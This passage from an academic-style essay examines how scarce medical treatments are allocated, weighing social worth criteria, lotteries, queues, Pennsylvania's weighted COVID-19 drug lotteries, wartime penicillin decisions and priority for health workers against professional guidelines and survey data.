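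Cordeiro-Rodrigues (2022), in *Operative public values as a tool for healthcare decisions*, replied that each of these objections applies equally to clinical criteria. Early in the pandemic, nobody knew whether a healthy patient over 80 or an obese diabetic under 30 was more likely to survive. Doctors already make moral decisions, and if they are badly prepared, medical schools can train them or a mixed committee can take over. On trust, he thought the public would more easily understand why a national chief medical adviser gets priority than why a person with diabetes goes ahead of a person with cancer. Clinical criteria also discriminate, because poverty and racism damage people's health and so make them less likely to survive intensive care.

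He also denied that clinical criteria are morally neutral. Choosing the patient who is most likely to live assumes that living longer is better, which is a value judgment. He recommended relying instead on what the political theorist Bhikhu Parekh called operative public values, the values that most members of a society share whatever their class or religion. Most patients would count as equal under these values, except for special cases such as a nurse working in the emergency or someone convicted of a serious crime.

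He is right about discrimination and right that every criterion needs a moral defence. Three decades earlier, Veatch had warned that medical criteria "may simply be social criteria in disguise", because patients with less education, money and support do worse after a transplant. Aquino, Rogers and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical Guidance for Hard Decisions*, found a related weakness in 21 intensive-care guidelines from 13 countries outside the United States. The guidelines relied on medical measures that seemed more objective than they were, and gave little or no help with reconciling conflicting criteria.

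But the parallel is weaker on uncertainty, because doctors can check predictions of survival against what happened. When those predictions are badly wrong, doctors can improve them, as they did during the pandemic. No comparable event can test a prediction of someone's worth. The moral judgments also differ, because survival is good for the patient who survives, whatever that patient believes about music or religion, whereas social worth is a patient's value to other people.

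Social worth would not cure the discrimination either. People made ill by poverty have often lost schooling and work to it too, so a productivity score would penalise them again. At Tygerberg, unemployed patients were far less likely to get a place than employed ones. Cordeiro-Rodrigues could answer that his shared values would not include employment. Excluding it would make the proposal fairer but leave very little of social worth. The adviser and the nurse have instrumental value in the emergency, the offender is a case of punishment, and the criterion gives no guidance on everybody else. He acknowledges that his claim about public trust rests on intuition.

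### Important patients and an online committee

Lavazza and Garasic (2022) suggest in *What if some patients are more “important” than others?* that most people would want a hospital to save Franklin Roosevelt during the Second World War, or Albert Einstein, even if he did not qualify for a ventilator under the ordinary rules. They suggest that most people would also be appalled if doctors took the ventilator from a patient entitled to it. Their proposal tries to respect both reactions.

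A national committee would decide who counts as important. Parliament would appoint a panel of, for example, 36 people, and 12 of them would be chosen by lot. They would be split into two groups on 12-hour shifts so that they could meet online within minutes of a hospital's call. They would have the patient's medical file and a biographical note, for which Lavazza and Garasic mention Wikipedia as a source. They might score the patient from 1 to 5 on fame and contribution to a field, likely future contribution, connection with a large group of people, general impact, and the effect of a sudden death. A decision would need a qualified majority, such as two-thirds.

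Approval would only allow the hospital to give the patient a volunteer's ventilator, without entitling the patient to it. The volunteer would have earlier signed a revocable promise to give up a place in intensive care, and staff would have to wake the volunteer from sedation to confirm the decision. The volunteer would not learn who the recipient was, and the family could receive no money.

Digital meetings remove one practical objection, that a committee as slow as Seattle's would be useless to someone who cannot breathe. Requiring consent avoids the wrong of taking a ventilator from an unwilling patient. But neither makes a patient's importance easier to judge. Lavazza and Garasic admit that there seem to be no unambiguous, quantifiable criteria for it, and they hesitate over whether a philosopher contributes more than a retired basketball champion. They hope for more precise judgments,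 possibly with the help of artificial intelligence, but greater precision would not settle how much value to give either career.

It is also unclear why only the famous should receive this gift. Lavazza and Garasic cite a 65-year-old nurse in Pittsburgh who reportedly wanted her ventilator to go to a younger patient, and a 72-year-old Italian priest who apparently turned his down and died. In their account, neither was acting for an important person. A scheme that let volunteers help whoever was next in line would allow the same generosity without a committee to rank lives.

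Other proposals include social worth more directly. *Whom Should Be Saved?* proposes a framework that uses fuzzy logic (a method of computing with vague categories) to allocate resources to COVID-19 patients. Its principles include family responsibilities and past or potential contributions to the community.

### Four hard cases

Rescher wrote that, other things being equal, a mother of four must take priority over a middle-aged bachelor. In *Value of Life*, Harris compares a young mother with an old, friendless widower and separates the reasons people might have for choosing her. She has more years ahead, those years may be fuller, and other people depend on her. Only the last reason concerns her family, so a fair test of whether family should count needs two patients of the same age with the same prognosis.

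The preference is still hard to dismiss in that test. The harm to six children is severe, and counting children is easier than estimating the value of a poem. This is the best case for letting a social fact count, and it doesn't depend on admiring the parent. But the preference would make a childless patient more likely to die because nobody depends on him, though having no dependents is hardly a wrong against society. Counting children would also credit an absent father and overlook a single woman who cares for her disabled brother. A society can support orphans in other ways, though it cannot replace a parent. At most, the children's interests would justify a tie-breaker, a much smaller role than half the points in Rescher's scheme.

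Rescher suggested choosing a brilliant surgeon over a skilful labourer because the surgeon will save many other lives. The strength of this argument depends on how many of those lives would be lost without her. If she performs 200 life-saving operations a year and colleagues could take over 190 of them, her survival saves 10 lives a year. In a remote hospital with no other surgeon, it might save all 200. Her claim to priority therefore depends on the shortage of surgeons rather than her brilliance or standing, and it is based on instrumental value when she is needed in an emergency.

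Cordeiro-Rodrigues treats serious criminals, such as convicted murderers, as the clear case of low social value, and he is probably right that most people would agree. F. M. Parsons, cited in Rescher's footnotes, similarly wrote that it would be nonsense to regard Hitler and Alexander Fleming, the discoverer of penicillin, as nearly equal in worth. Yet Parsons was suspicious of any method that had one person evaluate another, and asked who could show that a mayor's life was worth more than the humblest citizen's.

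Hitler is a misleading example because saving him would have led to more deaths. A murderer who is likely to kill again raises the same concern about future victims, but one who has served 20 years and is no longer dangerous does not. Putting him last for treatment could add death to the sentence the court imposed, without a trial and only if he fell ill during a shortage. Even if most people agree that he deserves this punishment, that doesn't make a triage officer the right person to carry it out.

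Childress allowed exceptions to his own rule for people so indispensable to the community that, to treat them, we would be willing to take the treatment away from a patient who already had it. A wartime president might qualify, or a scientist whose research was essential to national survival. According to Braio, Childress did not settle whether a scientist on the verge of curing cancer would qualify.

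If there is a 1 percent chance that her death would delay by a year a cure that saves 100,000 people annually, saving her would save 1,000 other lives on average. Giving the next patient an equal chance then seems to put far more lives at risk, and Veatch's refusal to count any amount of social benefit is hardest to accept here. But the same arithmetic would give priority to anyone who could claim a small chance of a great discovery, and hospitals cannot check such claims. Childress's second condition is a useful safeguard because if we would not disconnect another patient to save her, we probably do not believe that she is indispensable.

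### What professional codes say

Even some utilitarians have declined to use social worth. Lavazza and Garasic describe a utilitarian algorithm for allocating ventilators whose designers considered social benefit but did not endorse rules based on it because they are "liable to abuse and difficult to enforce fairly". Herreros and colleagues report that Spain's national bioethics committee rejected SEMICYUC's social value criterion within weeks but defended priority for health workers.

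Professional bodies have not rejected maximising benefit. Of the 21 guidelines that Aquino and colleagues reviewed, 13 expressly aimed at the greatest benefit for the greatest number. But the guidelines relied mainly on medical criteria, such as need and prognosis, which limit that benefit largely to patients' own health. The investment argument depends on removing this limit.

In opinion 11.1.3 of its Code of Medical Ethics, the current rule, the AMA asks physicians to advocate for fair allocation policies. These should be based on medical need, including urgency, the likelihood and duration of benefit, and the change in quality of life. In limited circumstances, they may also consider how much of the resource a patient would use. The opinion excludes social worth, perceived obstacles to treatment, a patient's contribution to the illness, past use of resources and "other non-medical characteristics".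 The 1993 report listed ability to pay first among its unacceptable criteria. The opinion no longer names it, but "other non-medical characteristics" covers it.

Physicians should also explain the policy to patients who are denied treatment. Under a social worth rule, that would mean telling a dying person that society needed somebody else more. Childress thought this would be unbearable to hear, but Basson thought people would feel terrible however the hospital had chosen.

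The AMA's opinion is stricter than Childress's position because it makes no exception for an indispensable president or scientist. Taken literally, its ban on considering non-medical characteristics also rules out giving priority to a nurse who would return to work and save other patients. The Spanish committee supported giving that priority.

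## Lotteries and waiting lists

Even when doctors reject social worth as a criterion, medical screening often leaves more suitable patients than places. James Childress proposed that doctors first identify the patients who could benefit from treatment, then leave the choice among them to chance, through a lottery or the order of arrival. He recalled in *Ethics and the Allocation of Organs for Transplantation* that he first made the case in a paper for a seminar on artificial and transplanted organs, during his second year of teaching at the University of Virginia.

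### The case for chance

Childress mainly argued that giving patients equal chances respects their equal right to life, while ranking them by social worth does not. He also followed the philosopher John Rawls in imagining a community that chose a rule before anyone knew their own talents or usefulness, or anyone else's. He thought self-interested people would then have to choose chance, because nothing else would guarantee each of them an equal opportunity. A lottery would also make selection committees unnecessary and give rich patients the same odds as everyone else. Childress added, a little cynically, that this might encourage the rich to pay for more machines.

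Paul Ramsey reached the same conclusion, writing that "men should stand aside as far as possible from the choice". Rabbi Walter Wurzburger objected in *Ethics of Responsibility* that we cannot abdicate this responsibility and that random choice is no more humane. He is right that nobody can stand aside completely, because someone has to adopt the lottery and decide who is medically fit to enter it. But officials who run a lottery only have to defend a general rule, which they can publish beforehand, rather than a judgment of each patient's worth.

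### Two places and ten patients

Proposals to use chance or order of arrival take several forms:

- In an equal lottery, every suitable patient has the same chance.
- In a weighted lottery, everyone has some chance, but certain patients get better odds for a stated reason.
- In a tie-break lottery, selectors rank patients by some other criterion and draw lots only among those who come out level. Thomas, Roope and colleagues (2025), in *Lottery or Triage?*, note that the US National Academy of Sciences recommended this for COVID-19 vaccines when a priority group was too large for the supply.
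- Under first come, first served, there is no draw, and patients get places in the order in which they arrive.

Suppose ten patients will die without treatment, and only two can be treated. Five have a 0.9 chance of survival if treated, and the other five have a 0.6 chance. Treating the patients most likely to survive saves 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 people on average. An equal lottery saves 2 × 0.75 = 1.5 on average, because 0.75 is the mean chance of survival with treatment across all ten patients.

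| Procedure | Average survivors | Survival chance of each stronger patient | Survival chance of each weaker patient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Likeliest survivors first, with lots among ties | 1.8 | 36% | 0% |
| Lottery weighted by chance of survival | 1.56 | 22% | 10% |
| Equal lottery | 1.5 | 18% | 12% |
| First come, first served | 1.2 to 1.8 | Depends on arrival | Depends on arrival |

Choosing the likeliest survivors therefore saves about three more people for every 20 places, but it cuts each weaker patient's chance of survival from 12 percent to zero. Whether this is justified depends on how much the patients' chances differ. If the two groups had chances of 0.9 and 0.85, the ranking would save only one more person for every 40 places, which seems a poor reason to exclude half the patients. If the chances were 0.9 and 0.1, an equal lottery would save 10 people for every 20 places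 instead of 18, and it would be hard to justify to the patients who died as a result.

The gain also depends on accurate predictions. If doctors mistakenly rank two of the weaker patients in the top five and two of the stronger ones in the bottom five, their ranking saves 1.56 people on average, barely more than the equal lottery.

A lottery saves fewer lives than a ranking by medical benefit, but this doesn't support choosing by social worth. If patients' social worth is unrelated to their prognosis, choosing by it saves 1.5 people on average, the same as the lottery.

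The example also shows a weakness in Childress's argument about advance agreement. A person who didn't know which group they would be in would have an 18 percent chance of survival if the patients most likely to survive were treated first, and 15 percent under an equal lottery. Anyone who wanted only the best odds would reject the lottery. Marc Basson, the utilitarian, could add that a social worth rule also offers 15 percent, plus whatever the productive survivors go on to do for everyone else. People would choose the lottery if they were cautious and cared most about not ending up in a group with no chance. Rawls thought people in this position would be cautious, but Childress's argument depends on that assumption, which doesn't follow from self-interest alone.

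### Why a queue is not a fair lottery

A queue works like a lottery only if patients arrive in random order, though Childress treated the two as versions of the same thing. In practice, patients join the list sooner than others who are equally ill if their doctor recognises the disease early, they know which hospital offers the treatment and they can get there. If ten people fall ill in the same week and two see a specialist within days, a queue guarantees places to those two.

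John and Millum (2020), in *First Come, First Served?*, argue that waiting time has no moral importance in itself, but they defend its use in some circumstances. Fairness forbids cutting the line where a sufficiently just queue already exists. A queue is also efficient, and comes close to the fairness of an equal lottery, when candidates are in similar circumstances. Patients often are not, because the causes of delay, such as poverty or living far from a hospital, are also unfair in themselves.

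Even serving a queue in order of arrival is open to argument. Filleul and Racine (2025), in *Envisioning a Living Ethics Approach to the Allocation of Scarce Resources*, discuss a proposal by Haustein and Jox that a mental health centre with too many referrals should take the most recent ones first. Filleul and Racine call the idea original and provocative, but think it has the same difficulties as other rules that experts deduce from principles.

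A queue does have the practical advantage that a hospital can treat each patient on arrival, without waiting to assemble a group for a draw. The Pennsylvania lotteries described below also made this possible.

### Is it irrational to draw lots?

In *Rationality and allocating scarce medical resources*, a reply to Childress, Forrester (1995) accepted that both random selection and social worth are rationally defensible as systems, but argued that random selection easily leads to particular choices that are irrational by any standard outside the draw. In the example above, an equal lottery gives both places to weaker patients about 22 percent of the time.

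The defense that good policies sometimes have bad results is weaker when the result is foreseeable, and here the doctors know every patient's prognosis before the draw. A better reply depends on why the choice looks irrational. If the reason is a large medical difference, the hospital can rank patients by prognosis first and draw lots only among those who are close. If the reason is a difference in social worth, calling the choice irrational assumes that social worth should count, which Childress denies.

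In *We Should Not Use Randomization Procedures to Allocate Scarce Life-Saving Resources*, Fumagalli (2021) examined six arguments for lotteries and found that they justify fewer lotteries than their supporters think. He believes hospitals should usually give the treatment directly to the patients with the strongest claims. He argues that two people's lives can be equally worthy even if one has a stronger claim to a particular treatment because they need it more or would benefit more. He also thinks exact ties are rare, and that a chance of treatment is not itself a benefit that could partly satisfy a patient's claim.

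The philosopher John Broome had defended lotteries by arguing that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. Suppose two patients' claims are weighted 51 to 49. If the hospital treats the first patient, the second gets nothing despite having almost as good a claim, whereas a weighted lottery would give him a 49 percent chance of treatment. If the claims are weighted 99 to 1, the patient with the weaker claim loses only a 1 percent chance when the hospital chooses directly. Fumagalli replies that Broome assumes fairness is proportional, and that on other views it is perfectly fair for the stronger claim to win. He adds that Broome doesn't show how small the difference must be before a lottery becomes the fairer choice.

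Fumagalli's distinction between lives and claims is a good answer to those who want an equal lottery among patients with very different prospects. His point about ties is less convincing. Exact ties may be rare, but doctors cannot reliably tell a 51 percent chance of survival from a 49 percent one, and a ranking based on such a difference mostly reflects measurement error. Fumagalli replies that decision makers can often find larger differences, and that when they cannot, a lottery is not the only acceptable way to break the tie. But an official who simply picks someone can favour a friend, which a properly run lottery prevents.

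He also warns that prejudice can affect who enters a lottery and what weights it uses. That is true, and it is a reason to publish the entry criteria and the weights. His own proposal has a similar gap, because he takes no position on what makes one claim stronger than another. Rescher could accept the proposal and still count past services to society as part of a patient's claim.

### Public support

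Surveys suggest that most people dislike lotteries for medical treatment. Thomas and colleagues told 15,380 people in 14 countries about a clinic with 500 doses of COVID-19 vaccine for 1,000 nurses. Half of the respondents read that the clinic would draw names, and half that independent doctors would choose the nurses who would benefit most. On a scale from 0 to 100, average agreement was 37 for the lottery and 61 for the doctors' choice. Agreement with the lottery ranged from 21 in Chile to 62 in India, but was lower than agreement with the doctors' choice in every country. In an earlier experiment described by Thomas and colleagues, most Dutch students judged two dying patients equally deserving of the only hospital bed, yet only 17 percent chose to flip a coin.

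Keßler and Krumpal (2025), in *Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage*, asked 1,998 people in Europe and North America to rate eight procedures for allocating ventilators, from 1 (not fair at all) to 6 (very fair). A lottery came last with 2.4. First come, first served scored 3.3, priority for people raising children 3.7, and priority for those most likely to survive 5.0.

The lottery in this survey ignored all individual characteristics, so people who rejected it might still accept one that followed a medical screen or only broke ties. The nurses' result is harder for Childress to explain, since they were a fairly similar group. He could still say that respondents roughly know how healthy and useful they are, unlike the people in his imagined community. The surveys don't refute his moral argument, but a hospital that introduces a lottery should not assume that patients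 already support it.

### Weighted lotteries in Pennsylvania

In the spring of 2020, American hospitals did not have enough remdesivir, an antiviral drug, for all their COVID-19 patients. The Pennsylvania Department of Health's *Ethical Allocation Framework for Emerging Treatments of COVID-19* prohibited hospitals from denying access because of "judgements about a person's worth". It also rejected both an equal lottery and first come, first served, on the grounds that neither would reduce health disparities or maximise the benefit to the community. It set out a weighted lottery as an example of an acceptable policy.

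A hospital set the basic chance of being offered the drug by dividing the number of available courses by the number of eligible patients it expected. With 25 courses for 100 patients, the basic chance was 25 percent. Living in one of the most disadvantaged areas raised a patient's chance by a quarter, to 31 percent, and so did being an essential worker. Patients with both characteristics had a 38 percent chance. A patient whom doctors expected to die within a year from another illness had half the basic chance, or 13 percent. Staff then drew a random number from 1 to 100 for each patient and offered the drug if the number was no higher than the patient's percentage. Each patient had only one draw, and two people witnessed it. Because the odds were set in advance, staff could run the draw as patients came in.

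The bonus for essential workers is the part that most resembles social worth. The University of Pittsburgh's *Model Hospital Policy for Fair Allocation of Scarce Medications to Treat COVID-19* (2020), which contains the same weights, gives workers priority "not because they are intrinsically more worthy" but for their instrumental value, and possibly in return for the risks they took. Grocery clerks, bus drivers and custodians got the same bonus as doctors. The team running the draw was not supposed to know patients' names, ages or race. Patients could appeal over factual mistakes, such as a wrong address, but not over disagreement with the policy.

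*A Multicenter Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce COVID-19 Therapeutics* (White, McCreary and colleagues, 2022) describes a lottery at 21 University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (UPMC) hospitals, which had 55 courses of a drug for 93 eligible patients over 24 days. When evidence emerged during the shortage that the drug helped patients already on ventilators less, the hospitals added another weight that halved those patients' chances of receiving it.

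Essential workers had an average chance of winning of 60 percent, compared with 47 percent in an equal lottery. People from disadvantaged areas had a 57 percent chance rather than 48, and those near the end of life had 26 percent rather than 42. These differences mostly follow from the weights. With so few patients, the differences in who actually won were not statistically significant. Black and white patients were about equally likely to win (61 and 59 percent), which White and colleagues considered an improvement on the usual disparities but not necessarily enough for equity. The lottery ran as planned on every eligible day, and the hospitals allocated every course. They had set the odds slightly high to avoid leaving any of the drug unused, and it ran out for the last three days of the shortage.

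UPMC held a larger lottery in the winter of 2021–22 for an antibody drug that protected people with weak immune systems. *Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Supply of COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody* (McCreary, Essien and colleagues, 2023) explains that the planners rejected first come, first served and referral by doctors because neither would give everyone a real opportunity. They searched medical records for eligible patients instead. More than 200,000 people might have qualified, but the first delivery contained 450 doses, so the planners restricted the draw to the 10,834 patients with the most severely weakened immune systems. Until supplies improved, this medical screen excluded far more people than the lottery did.

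Patients from disadvantaged neighbourhoods had two entries each in this draw. They made up 16.6 percent of the pool and won 29.1 percent of the doses. Only 125 of the 450 winners received the drug. Another 181 declined it, 86 did not answer repeated calls, 46 turned out to be ineligible, and 12 agreed but never had the injection. The drug was free, but patients could face a charge for the injection, and many of those who declined mentioned money.

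Black patients were 7.1 percent of the pool and 9.1 percent of the winners, but 2.4 percent of those who received the drug. Three of the 41 Black winners got it, compared with 118 of the 402 white winners. McCreary and colleagues found that staff had more trouble reaching Black patients by telephone, and that fewer of those they reached agreed to take the drug. They also found that more Black patients had become ineligible by the time of the call, for example because they were already in hospital or had caught COVID-19.

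## Usefulness in an emergency

The Pennsylvania lotteries gave essential workers better odds because other people needed their work during the pandemic. In the Second World War, American and British authorities allocated penicillin on similar grounds and went much further.

### Penicillin and the return to duty

In the United States, an expert committee gave penicillin to soldiers before civilians without consulting the public. According to Persad and colleagues, the committee considered how well the drug was likely to work and how quickly the patient could return to duty. The University of Pennsylvania's *Penicillin and the American Public* recounts that from July 1943 the War Production Board assigned the whole supply to the army, the navy, the Public Health Service and research. Hospitals could buy limited amounts from May 1944. The speed criterion favoured some unexpected patients, such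 as men with chronic gonorrhoea, whom penicillin returned "to duty within a few days", according to the US Army Service Forces' *ASF Monthly Report, Section 7, Health* (1943).

In May 1943, the British Army had to choose between giving penicillin to soldiers with gonorrhoea and giving it to the wounded. The soldiers with gonorrhoea were due to lead the invasion of Sicily, and the usual drugs did not cure the strain they had caught. *Gonorrhoea a question of tactics* (Howie, 1979) describes the debate that followed at the War Office, where Howie was a junior member of the pathology staff. Howard Florey, one of the developers of penicillin, and the surgeon Hugh Cairns wanted to keep the drug for research on war wounds. They argued that doctors already knew it cured gonorrhoea, so using it that way would teach them nothing. They also expected members of Parliament to ask why "scallywags" were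 getting penicillin while gallant wounded men went without.

The War Office referred the question to Downing Street. The file came back with a note in green ink, which staff took to be Winston Churchill's, ordering them to use the drug "to the best military advantage". The general in charge decided to treat the assault troops. Howie wrote this account from memory 36 years later and could not trace the file, so the note's exact wording is uncertain.

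The men with gonorrhoea got penicillin because they could soon fight. Medical urgency favoured the wounded. BMJ's *Winston Churchill and the Spirochaetes* (2013) points out that an infected wound can kill quickly, whereas a venereal infection can usually wait, though this blog post gives the disease as syphilis and the year as 1942. Social worth also favoured the wounded, since Florey and Cairns expected the public to think them more deserving.

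### Four tests

Four tests distinguish instrumental value from social worth:

- The task is specific. An official can name it, for example operating a ventilator, without judging the rest of the person's life.
- The task saves other people in the same emergency. Being useful to society in general is not enough.
- The person is hard to replace, like the only surgeon in a remote hospital.
- The priority ends with the emergency. A nurse who goes first during an epidemic has no better claim than anyone else to a kidney five years later.

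The assault troops pass three of these tests. They had a specific task, replacements would have needed training, and their priority would end once there was enough penicillin. It is doubtful whether they pass the second, because their task was to win a battle, which would save lives only if it shortened the war. Persad and colleagues warn against spending health resources on people who are not relevant to the health problem. They note that funeral directors might be essential to health in an influenza pandemic but not in a shortage of intensive-care beds. The penicillin decision is therefore a clear case of choosing by usefulness, but a poor precedent for a civilian hospital.

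Some critics think instrumental value is a form of social worth. Symons, Matthews and Tobin (2021), in *Why should HCWs receive priority access to vaccines in a pandemic?*, quote McGuire, Ausilio and Davis, who argue that ranking health workers first involves judging people's relative social value, and that such judgments are prone to hidden prejudice. Symons and colleagues reply that prejudice matters to a utilitarian only if it reduces the total benefit. Their reply does not address the harm to a patient who loses a place because of prejudice.

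A better reply is that outsiders can check a claim about a job, unlike a claim about a person's worth. A hospital can count how many people are able to repair its oxygen plant, for example. The critics are still right that prejudice can affect which jobs officials think of. Officials may remember the doctors but forget the cleaners.

### Rewards for past service

Instrumental value depends on what a person can still do, while reciprocity depends on what the person has already done, such as Ruth's nursing in the antiviral example.

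Symons and colleagues describe two versions of the argument from reciprocity. In one, health workers deserve a reward for their sacrifices. In the other, society has an implicit contract with them and owes them compensation for the extra risk. The second version would give them only enough priority to bring their risk back to that of other citizens, which does not necessarily mean first place in every queue.

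One objection is that health workers knew the risks when they chose the job. Symons and colleagues answer that a pandemic as serious as COVID-19 is a once-in-a-career event that nobody could reasonably expect. Their list of comparable pandemics weakens this answer, because it includes influenza in 1957, 1968 and 2009 and HIV from the early 1980s. A nurse who worked from 1960 to 2000 would have seen two. The argument is stronger for people who had no choice, such as nurses whose employers required them to treat infectious patients.

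Persad and colleagues think the strength of a claim depends on how serious the sacrifice was and how hard the person is to replace. In their view, past organ donors probably qualify, but laboratory staff who produce vaccines probably do not, because they run no serious risk and others could do the work. These staff may still have instrumental value while production continues.

People can also invoke reciprocity for a sacrifice someone else made. In November 1943, a Baltimore woman asked President Roosevelt for penicillin for her sick husband. "I gave Uncle Sam two sons," she wrote, according to the University of Pennsylvania. Her sons had taken the risk, and if their service could earn treatment for a relative, it is hard to say how many relatives should benefit.

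A reward can also be an incentive. *Rationing, Responsibility, and Vaccination during COVID-19* distinguishes arguments that value reciprocity for its effects from those that treat it as owed for its own sake. During the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, infected health workers could go to a well-equipped 25-bed unit in Monrovia, and many countries promised foreign volunteers the best possible care. These measures were meant to recruit staff. Unlike a debt, which is owed even to a nurse who would have come anyway, an incentive of this kind is justified only if it changes what people do.

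### Should health workers go first?

*Fair Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources in the Time of Covid-19*, published in March 2020 by Emanuel, Persad and colleagues, made the best-known case for giving health workers priority. One of its six recommendations was that tests, protective equipment, intensive-care beds, ventilators, drugs and vaccines should go first to front-line health workers and to people who keep critical infrastructure running. Workers who face a high risk of infection and are hard to replace had the strongest claim. The paper gave health workers priority because more patients would die if doctors and nurses fell ill, including patients who did not have COVID-19, and not because these workers were "somehow more worthy".

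The argument is weakest for ventilators. The New York State Task Force on Life and the Law (2015), which wrote the state's ventilator guidelines, considered giving health workers priority but rejected the idea because it thought a health worker sick enough to need a ventilator was unlikely to return to work. The planners' model assumed a six-week outbreak. COVID-19 lasted much longer and came in waves, so a nurse who was too sick to work in the first wave might have helped in the second. But she would still have been away when the shortage that justified her priority was at its worst.

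Suppose a ventilator would raise a nurse's chance of survival by 40 percentage points and another patient's by 60. Choosing the nurse saves 0.2 fewer lives on average. If one in 20 nurses saved gets back to work before the shortage ends, each one who returns must save 10 people whom no colleague could have saved to make up the difference (0.4 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.2). But if the two patients would benefit equally, even a small chance that the nurse will return in time is a reason to choose her. Doubt about whether health workers will return is therefore a good objection to putting them ahead of patients who would benefit more, but a weak objection to using their work as a tie-breaker.

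Emanuel and colleagues conceded that health workers might not return to work. They added that priority would recognise the risks these workers had taken and might discourage absenteeism. The first of these added arguments is about reciprocity and the second is about incentives. In the paper's summary of its principles, however, past contributions count only when factors such as expected benefit are equal. For ventilators, their reasoning supports a tie-breaker more strongly than the rule they proposed.

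Another objection is that the category keeps growing. The New York State Task Force on Life and the Law pointed out that respiratory therapists, orderlies, laundry and morgue workers, ambulance crews, police and firefighters also take risks and provide crucial services. Some ambulance crews are part-time volunteers, and an unpaid relative may be a disabled person's full-time carer. If all of them had priority, some communities might have no ventilators left for anyone else, including children.

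In the state's severe scenario, which the planners thought was probably too pessimistic, 18,619 patients would need a ventilator in the peak week, but only 2,836 ventilators would be available. A priority group that made up just over 15 percent of those patients could take every ventilator.

Seton Hall Law's *Understanding New Jersey's Ventilator Allocation Guidelines* explains that New Jersey gives priority to people "vital to the acute care response" only to break ties. The state wanted hospitals to interpret the phrase broadly, to cover people who help maintain "societal order" as well as those who treat patients, and thought it wrong to favour front-line doctors over the staff who disinfect hospital rooms. That is fairer to the cleaners, but people who help maintain "societal order" could include almost any public official.

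The clinicians who advised New York also disliked how it would look to write a rule reserving ventilators for themselves. A conflict of interest is a reason to let other people decide, even though it does not prove that a rule is wrong. There is some public support for a limited version of the rule. *Public voices on tie-breaking criteria and underlying values in COVID-19 triage protocols*, a review of public consultations, found that 60 percent of the studies considered priority for essential health staff, and that people were willing to use it to break ties. Reciprocity and solidarity came up in 30 percent of the studies. In *What are the views of Quebec and Ontario citizens*, some participants would have favoured health workers in a tie because they could save more lives after recovering, but there was little support for doing so out of gratitude.

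### Vaccines compared with ventilators

These objections are all weaker for vaccines. A vaccine can keep a nurse at work, so nobody has to guess whether she will recover in time. It may also stop her from infecting patients and colleagues. Symons and colleagues cite a study of British and American data in which front-line health workers were at least three times as likely as the general public to report a positive COVID-19 test. Vaccinating these workers first therefore also protects people at high risk, which is a medical reason to choose them.

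Widening the category also does less harm when supplies are growing. If bus drivers are vaccinated in the first month, a healthy office worker may have to wait until the third. The delay can be fatal for an older person, but most people who wait will still get a dose. A patient who loses a ventilator to a bus driver will probably die within hours or days.

The order within the category still matters. Symons and colleagues would first vaccinate staff who treat infected patients, then staff whose patients might be infected, and then those who support care indirectly. They would include a driver who regularly transports medical waste, but not a plumber who comes once to fix a hospital pipe. They accept that if a country could vaccinate everyone in about two months, it might be better to start with the elderly. Emanuel and colleagues put older people right after health workers and first responders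 for vaccines, but thought younger patients might go first for ventilators because they were likely to live longer if treated.

### Where usefulness ends

A parent of small children has a specific task and is very hard to replace, but the children's need for a parent has nothing to do with the epidemic and will outlast it. They will usually survive the loss, however badly they suffer. Parenthood therefore fails two of the four tests, although Keßler and Krumpal classified it as future benefit to others. When their respondents chose between pairs of invented patients, having children raised a patient's chance of getting the ventilator by 9.4 percentage points, while raising the chance of survival from 20 to 80 percent added 29.9 points. A parent might pass all four tests if she were the only person able to operate her child's breathing machine at home and the epidemic had made it impossible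 to find help.

Hospitals need the electricity that a power plant engineer helps supply, even though she treats no patients. Her claim to priority depends on how many others can do her job. If the control room needs five people and eight can run it, losing her endangers nobody, but if four of the eight are already ill, losing her could cut the power to a whole city's hospitals. That risk is a strong reason to vaccinate the control-room staff early, but a weaker reason to give one of them a ventilator, since she is no more likely than a nurse to be back at work in time. Daniel, the oxygen technician in the antiviral example, has a better claim to treatment because the drug would get him back to work within days.

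Whether a vaccine researcher qualifies for priority depends on the disease and the stage of her work. A cancer researcher fails the test of saving others in the same emergency, even if her work may eventually save more people. Someone developing a vaccine against the current epidemic can pass it, and because the work takes months, she has more time than a nurse to recover. But large teams usually develop vaccines, so a hospital would need evidence that her absence would delay this one. Volunteers who test the vaccine have a different claim, based on a contribution they have already made. Emanuel and colleagues would reward it only as a tie-breaker between patients with similar prognoses.

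A head of state has the highest rank of the four but usually one of the weakest claims, because most countries have a legal successor ready to take over, and ministers and officials run much of the emergency response. Persad and colleagues asked whether it is necessary to save every legislator in an influenza pandemic. A president might qualify if the succession were in dispute and the relief effort depended on her orders, but her own staff would probably be making that case to the hospital. Emanuel and colleagues warned that priority for critical workers must not become priority for the rich, famous or politically powerful, and noted that this had already happened with COVID-19 tests.

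### What the guidelines allow

The review by Aquino and colleagues shows how the first COVID-19 guidelines for intensive care dealt with these distinctions. They found 150 documents and included 21, using the versions current on 18 June 2020. They left out American guidelines because other researchers had already reviewed them. Most of the 21 were European, and only those from South Africa and the Philippines came from low- or middle-income countries. One researcher extracted the data and a second checked only a tenth of it, so the counts may contain some errors.

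| Factor | Guidelines that use it | Guidelines that reject it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Social value | 1 | 6 |
| Caring responsibilities | 5 | Not counted |
| Age | 12 | 3 |
| Disability | 9 | 1 |

Only the Spanish intensive care society's guideline favoured social value. Aquino and colleagues write that all the others prohibited it, but their table lists only six that did and another six that rejected social criteria in general. Those 12 are a clear majority of the 21 guidelines, though a smaller one than the text suggests. The remaining eight appear in neither group. Most guidelines that used age or disability combined them with medical factors, and whether that is discrimination is a separate dispute.

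All five guidelines that allowed priority for people with caring responsibilities also rejected either social value or social criteria in general. They evidently did not count caring for a child or a relative as social worth, but it is a fact about a patient's family role and has no bearing on prognosis. Some guidelines also took professional duties into account. Ireland's mentioned people "essential to managing the pandemic" and suggested that solidarity and reciprocity might justify priority for health workers. Ontario's excluded priority based on "political rank".

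Almost all the more recent work on vaccines agrees that health and essential workers should come first. *On value compatibility* describes a "tremendous consensus" for this, and its list of essential workers includes soldiers, police, food workers and teachers. There is less agreement about intensive care. In 2025 Keßler and Krumpal wrote that most experts would reject prosocial behaviour, such as volunteering, as a triage criterion, and the AMA's current opinion excludes all non-medical characteristics. But Emanuel and Persad kept both instrumental value and reciprocity in their 2023 framework.

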